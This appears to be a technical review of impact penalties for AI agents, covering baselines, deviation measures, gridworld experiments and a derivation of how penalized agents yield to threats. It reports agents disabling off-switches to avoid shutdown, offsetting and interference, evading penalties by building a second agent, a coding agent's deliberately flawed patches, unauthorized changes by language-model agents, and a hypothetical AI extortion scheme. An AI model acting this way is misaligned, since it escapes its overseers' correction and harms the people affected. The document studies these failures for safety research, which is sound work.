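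Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest that a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the missing parts of the reward, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a more ambitious hope that a powerful AI system would avoid causing a catastrophe simply because a catastrophe is a large change. Low impact might be easier to specify than the full range of human values.

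The general form is

total reward = task reward − β × d(next state; baseline state)

where d measures the deviation from the baseline and β sets how much the deviation counts. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but an agent under such a ban could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can break the eggs if the omelette is worth enough, and it still walks around the vase because the detour costs little.

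### Three baselines

All but the first baseline rely on a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then taken the no-op once.

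Suppose an agent starts with 10 units, and 1 unit spoils at every step whatever the agent does. It does nothing in the first step, then earns 2 units in the second and 1 in the third.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual holdings | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Starting-state baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inaction baseline | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | 9 | 8 | 9 |

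After the third step, the agent is 0 units from the starting-state baseline, 3 from the inaction baseline and 1 from the stepwise baseline. The starting-state baseline gives it a reason to prevent spoilage, since it is penalized for every unit that rots. The inaction baseline penalizes it for the 2 units it earned in the second step for as long as it has them, while the stepwise baseline penalizes it for them only once.

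A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it falls off and breaks, skipping the latest action wouldn't have saved it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two *inaction rollouts*, the sequences of states that would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. One starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state, and the vase breaks only in the first. A difference k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^k, so at γ = 0.9, a loss that begins two steps later and lasts forever counts at 81 percent of its full size.

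Only the first two baselines depend on the agent's past. Suppose an agent holds 10 units in a world where nothing changes unless it acts. A task offers a reward of 3 for giving up 4 units, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each unit below the baseline. Under either of the first two baselines, the agent refuses if it started with 10 units, because the penalty of 4 would exceed the reward. If it started with 6 and acquired the rest later, it accepts, because it would end at its baseline and receive no penalty. Its choice depends on how many units it started with, even though its present state and options are the same in both cases, so it has a reference point in the strict sense.

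With the stepwise baseline, the agent refuses in both cases, because doing nothing would leave it with 10 units. This agent also has a reference point, but it comes from the default action rather than the past. If the designer changed the penalty to treat giving up the units as the default, the agent would accept, even though its options and their results would be the same.

### Measuring the deviation

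The simplest measure, *unreachability*, depends on how hard it is to return to the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x is γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ_r is a discount factor, or 0 if there is no route. If chance affects N, reachability is the highest average value of γ_r^N the agent can achieve. Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the actual state. It penalizes only irreversible changes when γ_r = 1, but also penalizes changes that take time to reverse when γ_r is below 1.

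Unreachability can't distinguish a small irreversible change from a large one, because both get the maximum penalty of 1. An agent that has already broken one vase therefore pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* fixes this by counting how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

Here R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. Two vases, each intact or broken, give four states. If both are intact in the baseline, the agent can reach all four states from it. With γ_r = 1, breaking one vase leaves only two states reachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both leaves only one, so the penalty is 3/4.

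*Attainable utility*, which Krakovna and colleagues take from work by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each function, it takes the absolute difference between the best return the agent could achieve from the actual state and the best from the baseline, then averages these differences.

Relative reachability in this form penalizes only decreases in what the agent can do, while attainable utility penalizes increases too. A designer can use either rule with either measure. Suppose the task reward is 1 per unit the agent ends with, and d is the number of units between its holdings and the baseline. With β = 0.5, a penalty on decreases means that each unit below the baseline lowers the agent's net reward by 1.5, while each unit above it still adds 1, so λ is 1.5. If the penalty applies to any change, each unit above the baseline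 adds only 0.5, so λ is 3. If β were above 1, an agent with the second penalty would turn down free units. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent could do, not what it holds, so the extra weight falls on lost options.

The reference point disappears if the agent is penalized only for increases in the deviation. Naiff and Goel review one such penalty, γd(next) − d(current), where d is the deviation, and note that its total over an episode depends only on the final state. This is potential-based shaping with the deviation as the potential, so it doesn't change the agent's choices in an endless task where d is bounded.

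### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues (revised 2019) tested combinations of these baselines and measures in small grid worlds. They trained a Q-learning agent for 9,000 episodes with gradually less exploration, then for 1,000 with none, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored each agent from 0 for the undesired behavior to 1 for the desired behavior, and did not give the agent this score. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score, so the test was favorable to every penalty.

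In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, meaning it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't return to a state where it is uneaten, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Lowering β doesn't help, because both routes earn the same task reward and even a small penalty determines which one the agent takes.

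With the same baseline, unreachability avoided interference only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices. Both inaction baselines gave nearly perfect scores with every measure, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

In the vase world, a vase on a belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off during a 20-step episode. With the inaction baseline, many of the agents took the vase off, collected the 50 and put it back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every later step. It has already received the 50 and gets nothing more for keeping the vase safe, so it does better by returning to the baseline.

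Whether an agent offset its work depended on the measure. Every penalty on any change in the agent's options led to offsetting, because a saved vase gives the agent options that it wouldn't have in the baseline. Penalties that counted only lost options did not lead to offsetting when γ_r = 1, because the agent could still break the vase later and so had lost no options. Discounted attainable utility with a penalty only on decreases avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning. With the stepwise baseline, every agent left the vase off the belt, because it was penalized for moving the vase only once, when it received the reward.

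The box world tested the measures more than the baselines. The agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner, from which the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the side, where the agent can still move it. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability measure penalizes both pushes equally, so the agent took the shortest path with all three baselines. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer path.

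| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interference, except with unreachability | passed | passed, except with unreachability |
| Inaction | passed | offsetting with most measures | passed, except with unreachability |
| Stepwise inaction | passed | passed | passed, except with unreachability |

In a fourth world, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the starting-state baseline, no agent disabled the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled it if the penalty covered only decreases in their options, but not if it also covered increases. An agent that does nothing is shut off and can then reach nothing, so disabling the switch increases its options compared with the baseline, and a penalty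 on decreases doesn't apply. The pattern didn't hold in a similar world where interruption left the agent stuck but didn't end the episode. Krakovna and colleagues have no results for the stepwise baseline here, because their rollout method assumed a world without chance.

However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing increases can hinder the agent more in making desirable changes. Naiff and Goel add that an agent may get around this penalty, but not a penalty on decreases, by building a second agent whose abilities don't count as its own.

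These experiments show that each failure can occur, but they give little evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere. The researchers designed the sushi and vase worlds to bring out particular failures. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and computed how reachable every state was from every other, which is impractical in larger worlds.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

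The inaction baselines work best when the agent can safely do nothing. A cleaning robot usually can, but an agent driving along a winding road would crash if it stopped acting at any point. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which starts from the previous state, when the car is already moving. Lindner and colleagues observe that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same flaw if the agent takes over from a human driver mid-trip.

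The usual reply is to choose a better default, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues agreed that an expert could write a safe default policy for some tasks, but said this takes time and isn't always feasible. They considered safe defaults for continuous control an open problem.

Rollouts have a related weakness, because the designer usually predicts an action's delayed effects by assuming that the agent will do nothing afterwards. A jump, for example, is judged as if the agent would not try to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's own policy for the rollout that starts from the actual state.

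### When the agent should undo its work

Offsetting was a failure in the vase world, but designers sometimes want it. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default future, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. If the penalty applied to any change, the agent would even be penalized again for closing the door, because that saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

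The stepwise baseline thus avoids bad offsetting by removing the incentive for all offsetting, including offsetting that would prevent delayed harm. With the inaction baseline, the agent would close the door but also put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and other colleagues later proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains completed. In the vase world, the agent would then lose reward by letting the vase break.

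Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of completing the task. Many tasks don't end at a distinct moment. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid shutdown, as it would with a survival bonus. They suggest instead that the designer use a causal model to separate the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from all other effects, which it may undo. This requires a causal model and a task with a clear goal.

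Naiff and Goel think that some offsetting over a short period is desirable, but warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found a small version of this problem when they tested three ways of undoing an AI agent's edit to a file. Restoring the saved copy erased any changes that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the two versions preserved those changes when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created could erase a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so an agent penalized only for its distance from the starting state would receive no penalty.

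### When every action has large effects

In a chaotic world, tiny causes have large effects. Naiff and Goel give the example that lifting a finger could eventually change the weather and, through it, which people are born. If the world is measured in enough detail, its state after any action is very different from its state after a no-op, so the agent receives a large penalty for everything it does. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences more accurately, because it foresees more of these differences.

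Lowering β doesn't solve this. Lindner and colleagues explain that an agent with a high β may do nothing, while a β low enough to let it act may also let it cause harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harm from chaos. Designers often start with a high β and lower it until the agent does its job, but a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

One remedy is to describe the world in coarser terms, such as average air pressure instead of the position of every molecule. Lindner and colleagues reply that small causes can affect coarse features too, including the weather, and that an advanced agent may need to choose its own level of detail. Another remedy, which they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. If lifting a finger changes the date of a storm but not the chance of one in any given week,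 the agent has had almost no impact by this standard. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that used this idea.

An agent can't tell from the size of a change whether the change is bad, even if the size is measured well. In another of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. To prevent this, the designer has to specify which changes matter, and avoiding that work was much of the appeal of an impact penalty.

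### Defaults for language-model agents

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, for instance, chose it for an agent design in 2025.

 The paper gives two reasons: the agent pays for each action only once, and it pays nothing for doing nothing.

For agents built on language models, the comparison is often with a cautious alternative instead of a literal no-op. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weaker models score each action that an agent proposes. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores and the scores for a default action:

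penalty(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default)|

Here qᵢ(a) is the score that overseer i gives to action a. The system picks the action with the highest value to the agent minus β times the penalty. Because the differences are absolute, an action is penalized even when an overseer scores it higher than the default. The system raises β after a harmful action and lowers it slightly after a harmless one, so no one has to find the right β in advance.

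In one experiment, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues, and the most thorough patch often contained a deliberate security flaw. The default was the patch that took the least work. With a target of 5 percent for flawed patches, the system chose one 5.0 percent of the time and solved 14.3 percent of the issues. Always choosing the default solved 12.0 percent. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 percent, but the chosen patch was flawed 55.0 percent of the time. The method's guarantee assumes that the default is harmless, so the method has the same problem as the driving agent. The reference point here is also part of the selection rule, not the language model, which is never trained on the penalty.

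Some evaluations drop the comparison with inaction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation on 201 office tasks and compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorized. If the user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a series, canceling that meeting is fine, however much it changes, but canceling the whole series is a violation. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. An authorization list avoids penalizing the task itself, but someone has to write one for every task.

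### Judging an agent from outside

People can also use a baseline to assess an agent without making the baseline part of what the agent maximizes. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define *baseline value* as the expected return, by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm. They contrast this with the baselines in impact penalties, which measure and constrain what an agent does.

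To say how much harm an agent has done, they add a second level, *orthogonal value*. This is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences, such as a world in an arbitrary arrangement. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

performance ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

Baseline value doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so subtracting it from the agent's return wouldn't change any of the agent's choices. The agent doesn't need to know that anyone is making the comparison. An agent can fall below baseline value whether it has no reference point or is strongly attached to its starting state.

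Marklund and colleagues' grid example illustrates the second case. Human activity has already brought the world close to the state people want, and would bring it closer if nobody deployed the agent. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting state and 3.7 from further improvement, while orthogonal value is 0. An agent that froze this world in its starting state would not deviate from a starting-state baseline, but its performance would be only 4.1, 47 percent of the way from baseline value to orthogonal value.

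## How would an agent with an impact penalty answer a demand?

The answer depends on the penalty's baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gives in to a demand at the same probability of punishment as an agent with no penalty. If the baseline is inaction, it takes a higher probability of punishment to make the agent give in, but only when the agent can refuse by doing nothing. These results follow from the definitions of the penalties. No published experiment seems to have tested how an agent with an impact penalty responds to a threat, though two in grid worlds come close.

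### The thresholds

In the example of the two threats, suppose the agent's utility is the number of units it ends up with. The deviation is the number of units between its holdings and the baseline, and β = 0.5, so each unit of deviation costs half a unit of utility. Doing nothing means refusing the compellent demand, or leaving the 4 units alone under the deterrent threat. (Relative reachability and attainable utility count the agent's options instead of its holdings, so the exact figures apply only to this example.)

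An impact penalty might subtract 0.5 for each unit of change from the starting state. Under the compellent threat, the baseline is 10 units. Giving in leaves the agent with 6 units and a penalty of 2, for a total of 4. Refusing is worth 10 without punishment and 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 with it, so the agent gives in once the probability of punishment, p, reaches 6/10.5, or about 0.57. Under the deterrent threat, the baseline is 6, so leaving the disputed units alone is worth 6. Taking them is worth 8 without punishment and 1.5 with it, so the agent leaves them alone once p reaches 2/6.5, or about 0.31.

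With the inaction baseline, the deterrent threshold stays the same, because an agent that does nothing keeps its 6 units. Under the compellent threat, an agent that does nothing has refused, so the baseline is 3 in the runs where punishment would follow a refusal and 10 in the runs where it would not. An agent that gives in ends with 6 units, so it deviates by 3 units in the runs with punishment and by 4 in the others:

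- refusing is worth 10 − 7p, with no penalty
- giving in is worth 6 − 0.5 × [4(1 − p) + 3p] = 4 + 0.5p

The two are equal at p = 0.80.

The stepwise baseline gives the same thresholds as the inaction baseline if punishment is immediate. If punishment comes one step later and the designer uses no rollouts, the agent is penalized for its own move when it makes it, but not for the punishment, which by then would arrive whatever the agent did next. Giving in is worth 4 and refusing is worth 10 − 7p, so the compellent threshold is 6/7. Taking the units is worth 8 − 7p, so the deterrent threshold is 2/7.

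| Penalty | Baseline | Compellent threshold | Deterrent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Any change | starting state | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Any change | inaction | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Any change | stepwise, punishment a step later | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Decreases only | starting state | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Decreases only | inaction | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Decreases only | stepwise, punishment a step later | 0.86 | 0.57 |

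The inaction figures assume that the designer compares outcomes under the same random events. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue for this with the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would knock over the vase, and should avoid breaking it the rest of the time, so the comparison should be with what would have happened this time, not with an average. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

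The threshold depends heavily on this assumption. If the designer compared each outcome with the average result of refusing, 10 − 7p, the agent would incur a penalty even for doing nothing, because it would end with either 10 or 3, never the average. Its compellent threshold would fall from 0.80 to about 0.41, below that of an agent with no penalty.

### The starting-state penalty is loss aversion

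A penalty on decreases from the starting state turns an agent with linear utility into a loss-averse one. Let h₀ be the agent's starting holdings, h its final holdings and x = h − h₀ the change. The agent maximizes the expected value of

h − β × max(h₀ − h, 0)

Subtracting the constant h₀ changes no choice and leaves

x if x ≥ 0, and (1 + β)x if x < 0

This is the value function of a loss-averse agent with λ = 1 + β and no curvature. The two agents make the same choice in every gamble, not just in these two threats. At β = 0.5, λ is 1.5, and the formula for the deterrent threshold, 4/(4 + 3λ), gives 0.47, as in the table. A designer who wanted to match the average human λ of 1.955 would set β to about 0.96.

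The proof holds only if utility and deviation are in the same units and the penalty applies once. If the penalty applied at each of n steps but the agent received its utility only at the end, λ would be 1 + nβ. For a penalty on any change, the same argument gives λ = (1 + β)/(1 − β). As before, λ cancels out of the compellent threshold, which stays at 0.57.

The starting state is the agent's state when its run began, which may be long before the threat. Suppose the agent began with 6 units, earned 4 more, and now faces a demand for those 4. Handing them over would return it to this baseline. Its threshold is then 0.31 with a penalty on any change and 0.47 with a penalty on decreases, so it gives up earned units more easily than units it started with.

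### Why the inaction baseline makes an agent resist

The inaction baseline already includes the carried-out threat. An agent that refuses and suffers the punishment loses 7 units but incurs no penalty, since the same thing would have happened had it done nothing. An agent that gives in is penalized for changing the course of events. Krakovna and colleagues defend this feature in general terms, arguing that a default course of action can have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't side effects of its actions.

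Under their formal definition, a penalty creates an incentive to interfere if the best policy under the penalty alone, without the task reward, departs from the baseline policy. In the compellent case, the inaction penalty alone always favors refusing, even when punishment is certain, because refusing is the baseline policy. The starting-state penalty alone favors giving in once p passes 4/7. The utility has the same threshold, so adding this penalty does not change it.

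The resistance grows with β. For a penalty on any change, the compellent threshold under the inaction baseline is

4(1 + β) / (7 + β)

This threshold reaches 1 at β = 1. Above that, the agent would rather end with 3 units than hand over 4 and end with 6, because having 3 units more than the baseline also counts as a deviation. The deterrent threshold, 4(1 − β)/(7 − β), falls to 0 at β = 1, and the agent then leaves the 4 units alone even if nobody threatens it. If its default were to refuse, a system that raises β after a harmful action, as Overman and Bayati's does, could therefore become harder to compel and easier to deter with each increase.

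### Seizing first and threatening afterwards

A threatener can get around this resistance by taking the 4 units first and then threatening to punish the agent for taking them back. The agent now has 6 units and can either leave things as they are or recover the 4 units and risk ending with 3.

The seizure would have happened even if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline is now 6. Recovering the units counts as a departure from that baseline, and an agent penalized for any change gives way at 0.31. The starting-state baseline is still 10, and an agent that uses it holds out to 0.57, as it did against the demand. If only decreases are penalized, the agent gives way at 0.47 with the inaction baseline and at 0.57 with the starting-state baseline.

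When the probability of punishment is 0.5, the inaction agent refuses to hand over 4 units but lets a threatener keep them once it has them. A threatener can exploit this at probabilities from 0.31 to 0.80. It can exploit the loss-averse agent whose reference point moves with its holdings in the same way, but only from 0.40 to 0.57.

This weakness is hard to separate from the purpose of the inaction baseline. In the sushi world, the baseline stopped the agent from taking a dish from the person about to eat it, but nothing in the penalty distinguishes a diner from a thief. In the comments on Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, one reader asked whether an impact measure should judge the baseline itself, since the default isn't always what should happen. Vika replied that the baseline only describes what happens by default, and that specifying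 what should happen usually takes human input specific to the environment.

### Small seizures under the stepwise baseline

The stepwise baseline is recalculated from the previous state at each step, so the agent can lose everything in small pieces without ever being below its baseline when it decides. Suppose a threatener takes 1 unit at a time and threatens, in the same proportion as before, to take 1.75 if the agent recovers it, and that the agent's response doesn't affect later seizures. If the penalty applies to any change and the punishment comes a step later, recovering a unit gains 1, incurs a penalty of 0.5 and risks a loss of 1.75. The agent therefore gives in each time the probability of punishment is about 0.29 or higher. At a probability of 0.35, a threatener could take all 10 units in ten steps, whereas an agent with no penalty would try to recover each one.

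The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the seizures would have happened anyway. The two baselines give different thresholds when the agent's own action made the seizures possible. In Vika's version of the example, strangers may come in through the open front door. If one of them takes the units one by one, the stepwise baseline includes each loss, and the threshold for recovering a unit is still 0.29. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the door would never have been open and the agent would still have 10 units, so the threshold is 0.57.

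Vika also suggests a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, which would protect earnings. The agent that began with 6 units and earned 4 has an inaction baseline of 6 if nobody would have threatened it without those earnings. With that baseline, it gives up the 4 units at 0.31. If the baseline restarts when it earns them, it holds out up to 0.80.

### Does refusing discourage threats?

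An agent known to refuse should attract fewer demands. A threatener that can punish a refusal with probability 0.6 gains nothing by making a demand of an agent with a threshold of 0.80, because the agent will refuse. If punishing leaves the threatener at all worse off, it does better to make no demand. But it can still seize the units first, so a reputation for refusing may only change the form of the threat.

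Reputation also matters to the agent. Suppose giving in leads to another demand for 1 unit, which the agent will also meet, while refusing leads to no further demands. The threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.71 for an agent with no penalty, and from 0.80 to 0.88 under the inaction baseline with a penalty on any change. The agent needs no special rule about reputation for this, as long as it foresees the second demand.

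However, the inaction baseline includes the punishment only if the threatener would have threatened an agent that never acted. A threatener that picks its targets by their past behavior might not threaten such an agent, because it would never hand anything over. The baseline would then be 10 with no punishment, the threshold would drop to 0.57, and a demand backed by a probability of 0.6 would succeed after all. The same happens if inaction means that nobody ever switched the agent on, provided the 10 units would otherwise have stayed where they were. According to Lindner and colleagues, Armstrong and Levinstein defined inaction this way.

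Koen Holtman, another commenter on Vika's post, argued that catastrophic power-seeking arises mainly when two or more power-seeking parties with different goals meet, and that researchers need models with at least two players to study it. Alex Turner answered that it should be enough to keep the AI from gaining much power. Holtman's argument seems stronger for threats, because the threshold depends on what the threatener would have done to a different agent, and a penalty formula with only one player doesn't determine that.

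### When giving in is the default

Sometimes an agent complies by doing nothing. The 4 units might leave its account automatically unless it blocks the transfer. The inaction baseline is then 6, so blocking the transfer departs from the baseline, and the agent gives in at a threshold of 0.31. The reverse can also happen, where 4 units will reach the agent unless it cancels them, and someone threatens to punish it if it lets them arrive. The table gives the thresholds for a penalty on any change.

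| Situation | Doing nothing amounts to | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over 4 of 10 units | defying | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Let 4 of 10 units leave automatically | yielding | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Leave 4 seized units with the threatener | yielding | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Don't take 4 more units | yielding | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cancel 4 units that are on their way | defying | 0.31 | 0.80 |

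Under the starting-state baseline, the threshold depends on whether the agent stands to lose units or gain them. Under the inaction baseline, it depends only on what happens if the agent does nothing. A designer or threatener who controls that default can therefore move the threshold from 0.80 to 0.31 without changing any of the possible outcomes.

A designer could choose a default other than a literal no-op. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. With that baseline, the agent would hold out to 0.80 if the human would have refused and give in at 0.31 if the human would have paid. In the same comment thread, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand for what normally happens. He also liked comparing outcomes with the current state, but thought this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown,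 since letting itself be shut down would count as a very large change.

### The nearest experiments

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested a similar demand, with shutdown in place of a handover. In their version of the off-switch world, the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. The penalty used 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions and a weight of 0.67. Agents that planned ahead and were penalized for any change left the switch alone under the inaction and stepwise baselines, but disabled it under the starting-state baseline or when penalized only for decreases.

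The order agrees with the derivation, in which an agent with an inaction baseline gives way more easily than one with a starting-state baseline when complying is the default. But this world has no punishment for disabling the switch, so it can't show a threshold. Krakovna and colleagues also found the opposite result in their version, where no agent with a starting-state baseline disabled the switch. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1, while Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 and kept the best.

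An agent that learned without a model of the world disabled the off-switch even with the stepwise baseline. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 per step spent switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is then 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would make the penalty 250 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996. A threat with a late deadline could mislead such an agent in the same way.

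In another of their worlds, a pallet moves toward a person, and the agent can block it while heading for its goal. Only the agent with the starting-state baseline blocked it. The others let it continue, much as the inaction agent lets a threatener keep what it has taken.

Recent experiments with threats tested language models, not agents with an impact penalty. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one model tried to get another to approve a request, in some runs by threatening it. When the target rejected the request despite a threat, it named the coercion in 80 percent of cases and wrote in 77 percent that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. The target approved the request after a threat 943 times. Those approvals contained 71 sentences that mentioned the threat or its consequences, none of which gave the threat as a reason. Because a model's written reasons may differ from what caused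 its decision, these figures don't establish a threshold for yielding.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to empty or silly ones, such as a protester's threat to stop watering their own houseplants. That prompt largely sets the model's threshold for giving in. A direct test of the figures derived here would need an agent trained with a known baseline and β, tested across a range of values of p.

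### Would a low-impact agent make threats itself?

In a forum discussion of attainable utility, one participant worried that an AI might cause extreme suffering as part of an extortion scheme. Extortion can take very little physical action, so it might be the lowest-impact way to reach some goals. A defender of the measure replied that a penalty on any change also covers gains in power. The defender added that a threat would greatly change the chance that people switch the agent off, and that the penalty would count this too. The first participant answered that the agent might extort a different group and force them to keep quiet.

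The defender also argued that such a threat wouldn't be credible, because the measure evaluates each action as if the agent did nothing afterwards. But this inaction is only an assumption of the measure, and a target who knows that the agent will keep acting can still believe the threat. The defender was reluctant to claim that no such agent would ever extort anyone, and the two didn't settle the question.

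In the running example, much depends on whose holdings the penalty covers. Suppose the threatener has a penalty on any change with β = 0.5, and its target hands over 4 units. If only the threatener's own holdings count, it gains 4, loses 2 to the penalty and nets 2. If the target's holdings count too, the deviation is 8, the penalty is 4, and the threatener nets nothing. Carrying out the punishment would also incur a penalty of 3.5 for the target's loss of 7, which makes the threat less believable.

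*Be Considerate* (2021) takes this second route by adding a reward for the future welfare and agency of others. The designer can weight individuals and groups differently, so an agent might still gain by threatening someone whose losses carry little weight. A penalty on increases in the agent's own abilities leaves the loophole that Naiff and Goel describe, because the agent could build a second agent to make the threats.

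## Do agents pick up reference points from the way they are trained?

Agents can pick up reference points in training, but the most common learning rules don't create lasting ones. These rules often compare a reward with an expectation, usually only to correct an estimate or make learning more stable, though the comparison resembles counting gains and losses. Some other rules contain a reference point, and language models may copy one from human writing.

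A reference point can be in the training objective, in the learning rule that determines how each experience changes the agent, or in the resulting policy. It can be in one of these without being in the others.

### The baseline in policy-gradient methods

A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it led to a high return. The basic version, REINFORCE, changes the policy after each try in proportion to

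(G − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here G is the return, π(a) is the probability of the action taken, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The number b is called the baseline (it has nothing to do with the baseline of an impact penalty) and is often a running average of past returns. Returns above b encourage an action and returns below b discourage it, so b looks like a reference point. But its average effect is zero:

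Σ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the policy can't change their sum. The proof works even if b differs between states, as long as it doesn't depend on the action.

Suppose an agent has 10 units and is equally likely to keep them all or give up 4. Its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of keeping them all. The slope of log π(a) with respect to this parameter is 0.5 for keeping them all and −0.5 for giving up 4.

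| Baseline | Change after keeping 10 | Change after giving up 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 20 | −5 | +7 | +1 |

The average is the same in every row, but the baseline can greatly change a single run of training. With a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0, an agent that first gives up 4 units has a 5 percent chance of keeping them next time. With a baseline of 8, the chance is 73 percent whichever action it tried first. A low baseline can therefore make an agent repeat its early actions, while a high one pushes it to try something else. Smaller steps reduce the difference because more tries go into each change of policy.

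A reference point inside a curved or kinked value function doesn't cancel in this way. *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (Velez, 2026) compared REINFORCE, using a moving-average baseline, with Lepel and Barakat's prospect-theory method. The agents crossed a windy grid beside a cliff, with rewards of 100 for reaching the goal, 3 for falling and −1 for each step. REINFORCE always took the safe path. The prospect-theory agent took the risky path 28 percent of the time, with a reference point close to the best return available on that path. The prospect-theory method also distorts probabilities, so the reference point may not explain the whole difference.

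### Surprises as gains and losses

Many other methods learn from prediction errors. The agent estimates the value V of each state, and after each step it computes

δ = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

The agent then raises its estimate V(current state) if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. Beggs (2015), in *Reference Points and Learning*, describes δ as a measure of elation or disappointment, with the expectation as the reference point. In ordinary learning, positive and negative surprises of the same size move the estimate by the same amount. Once the estimate is right, the surprises average to zero and the agent chooses by expected return, so no reference point remains.

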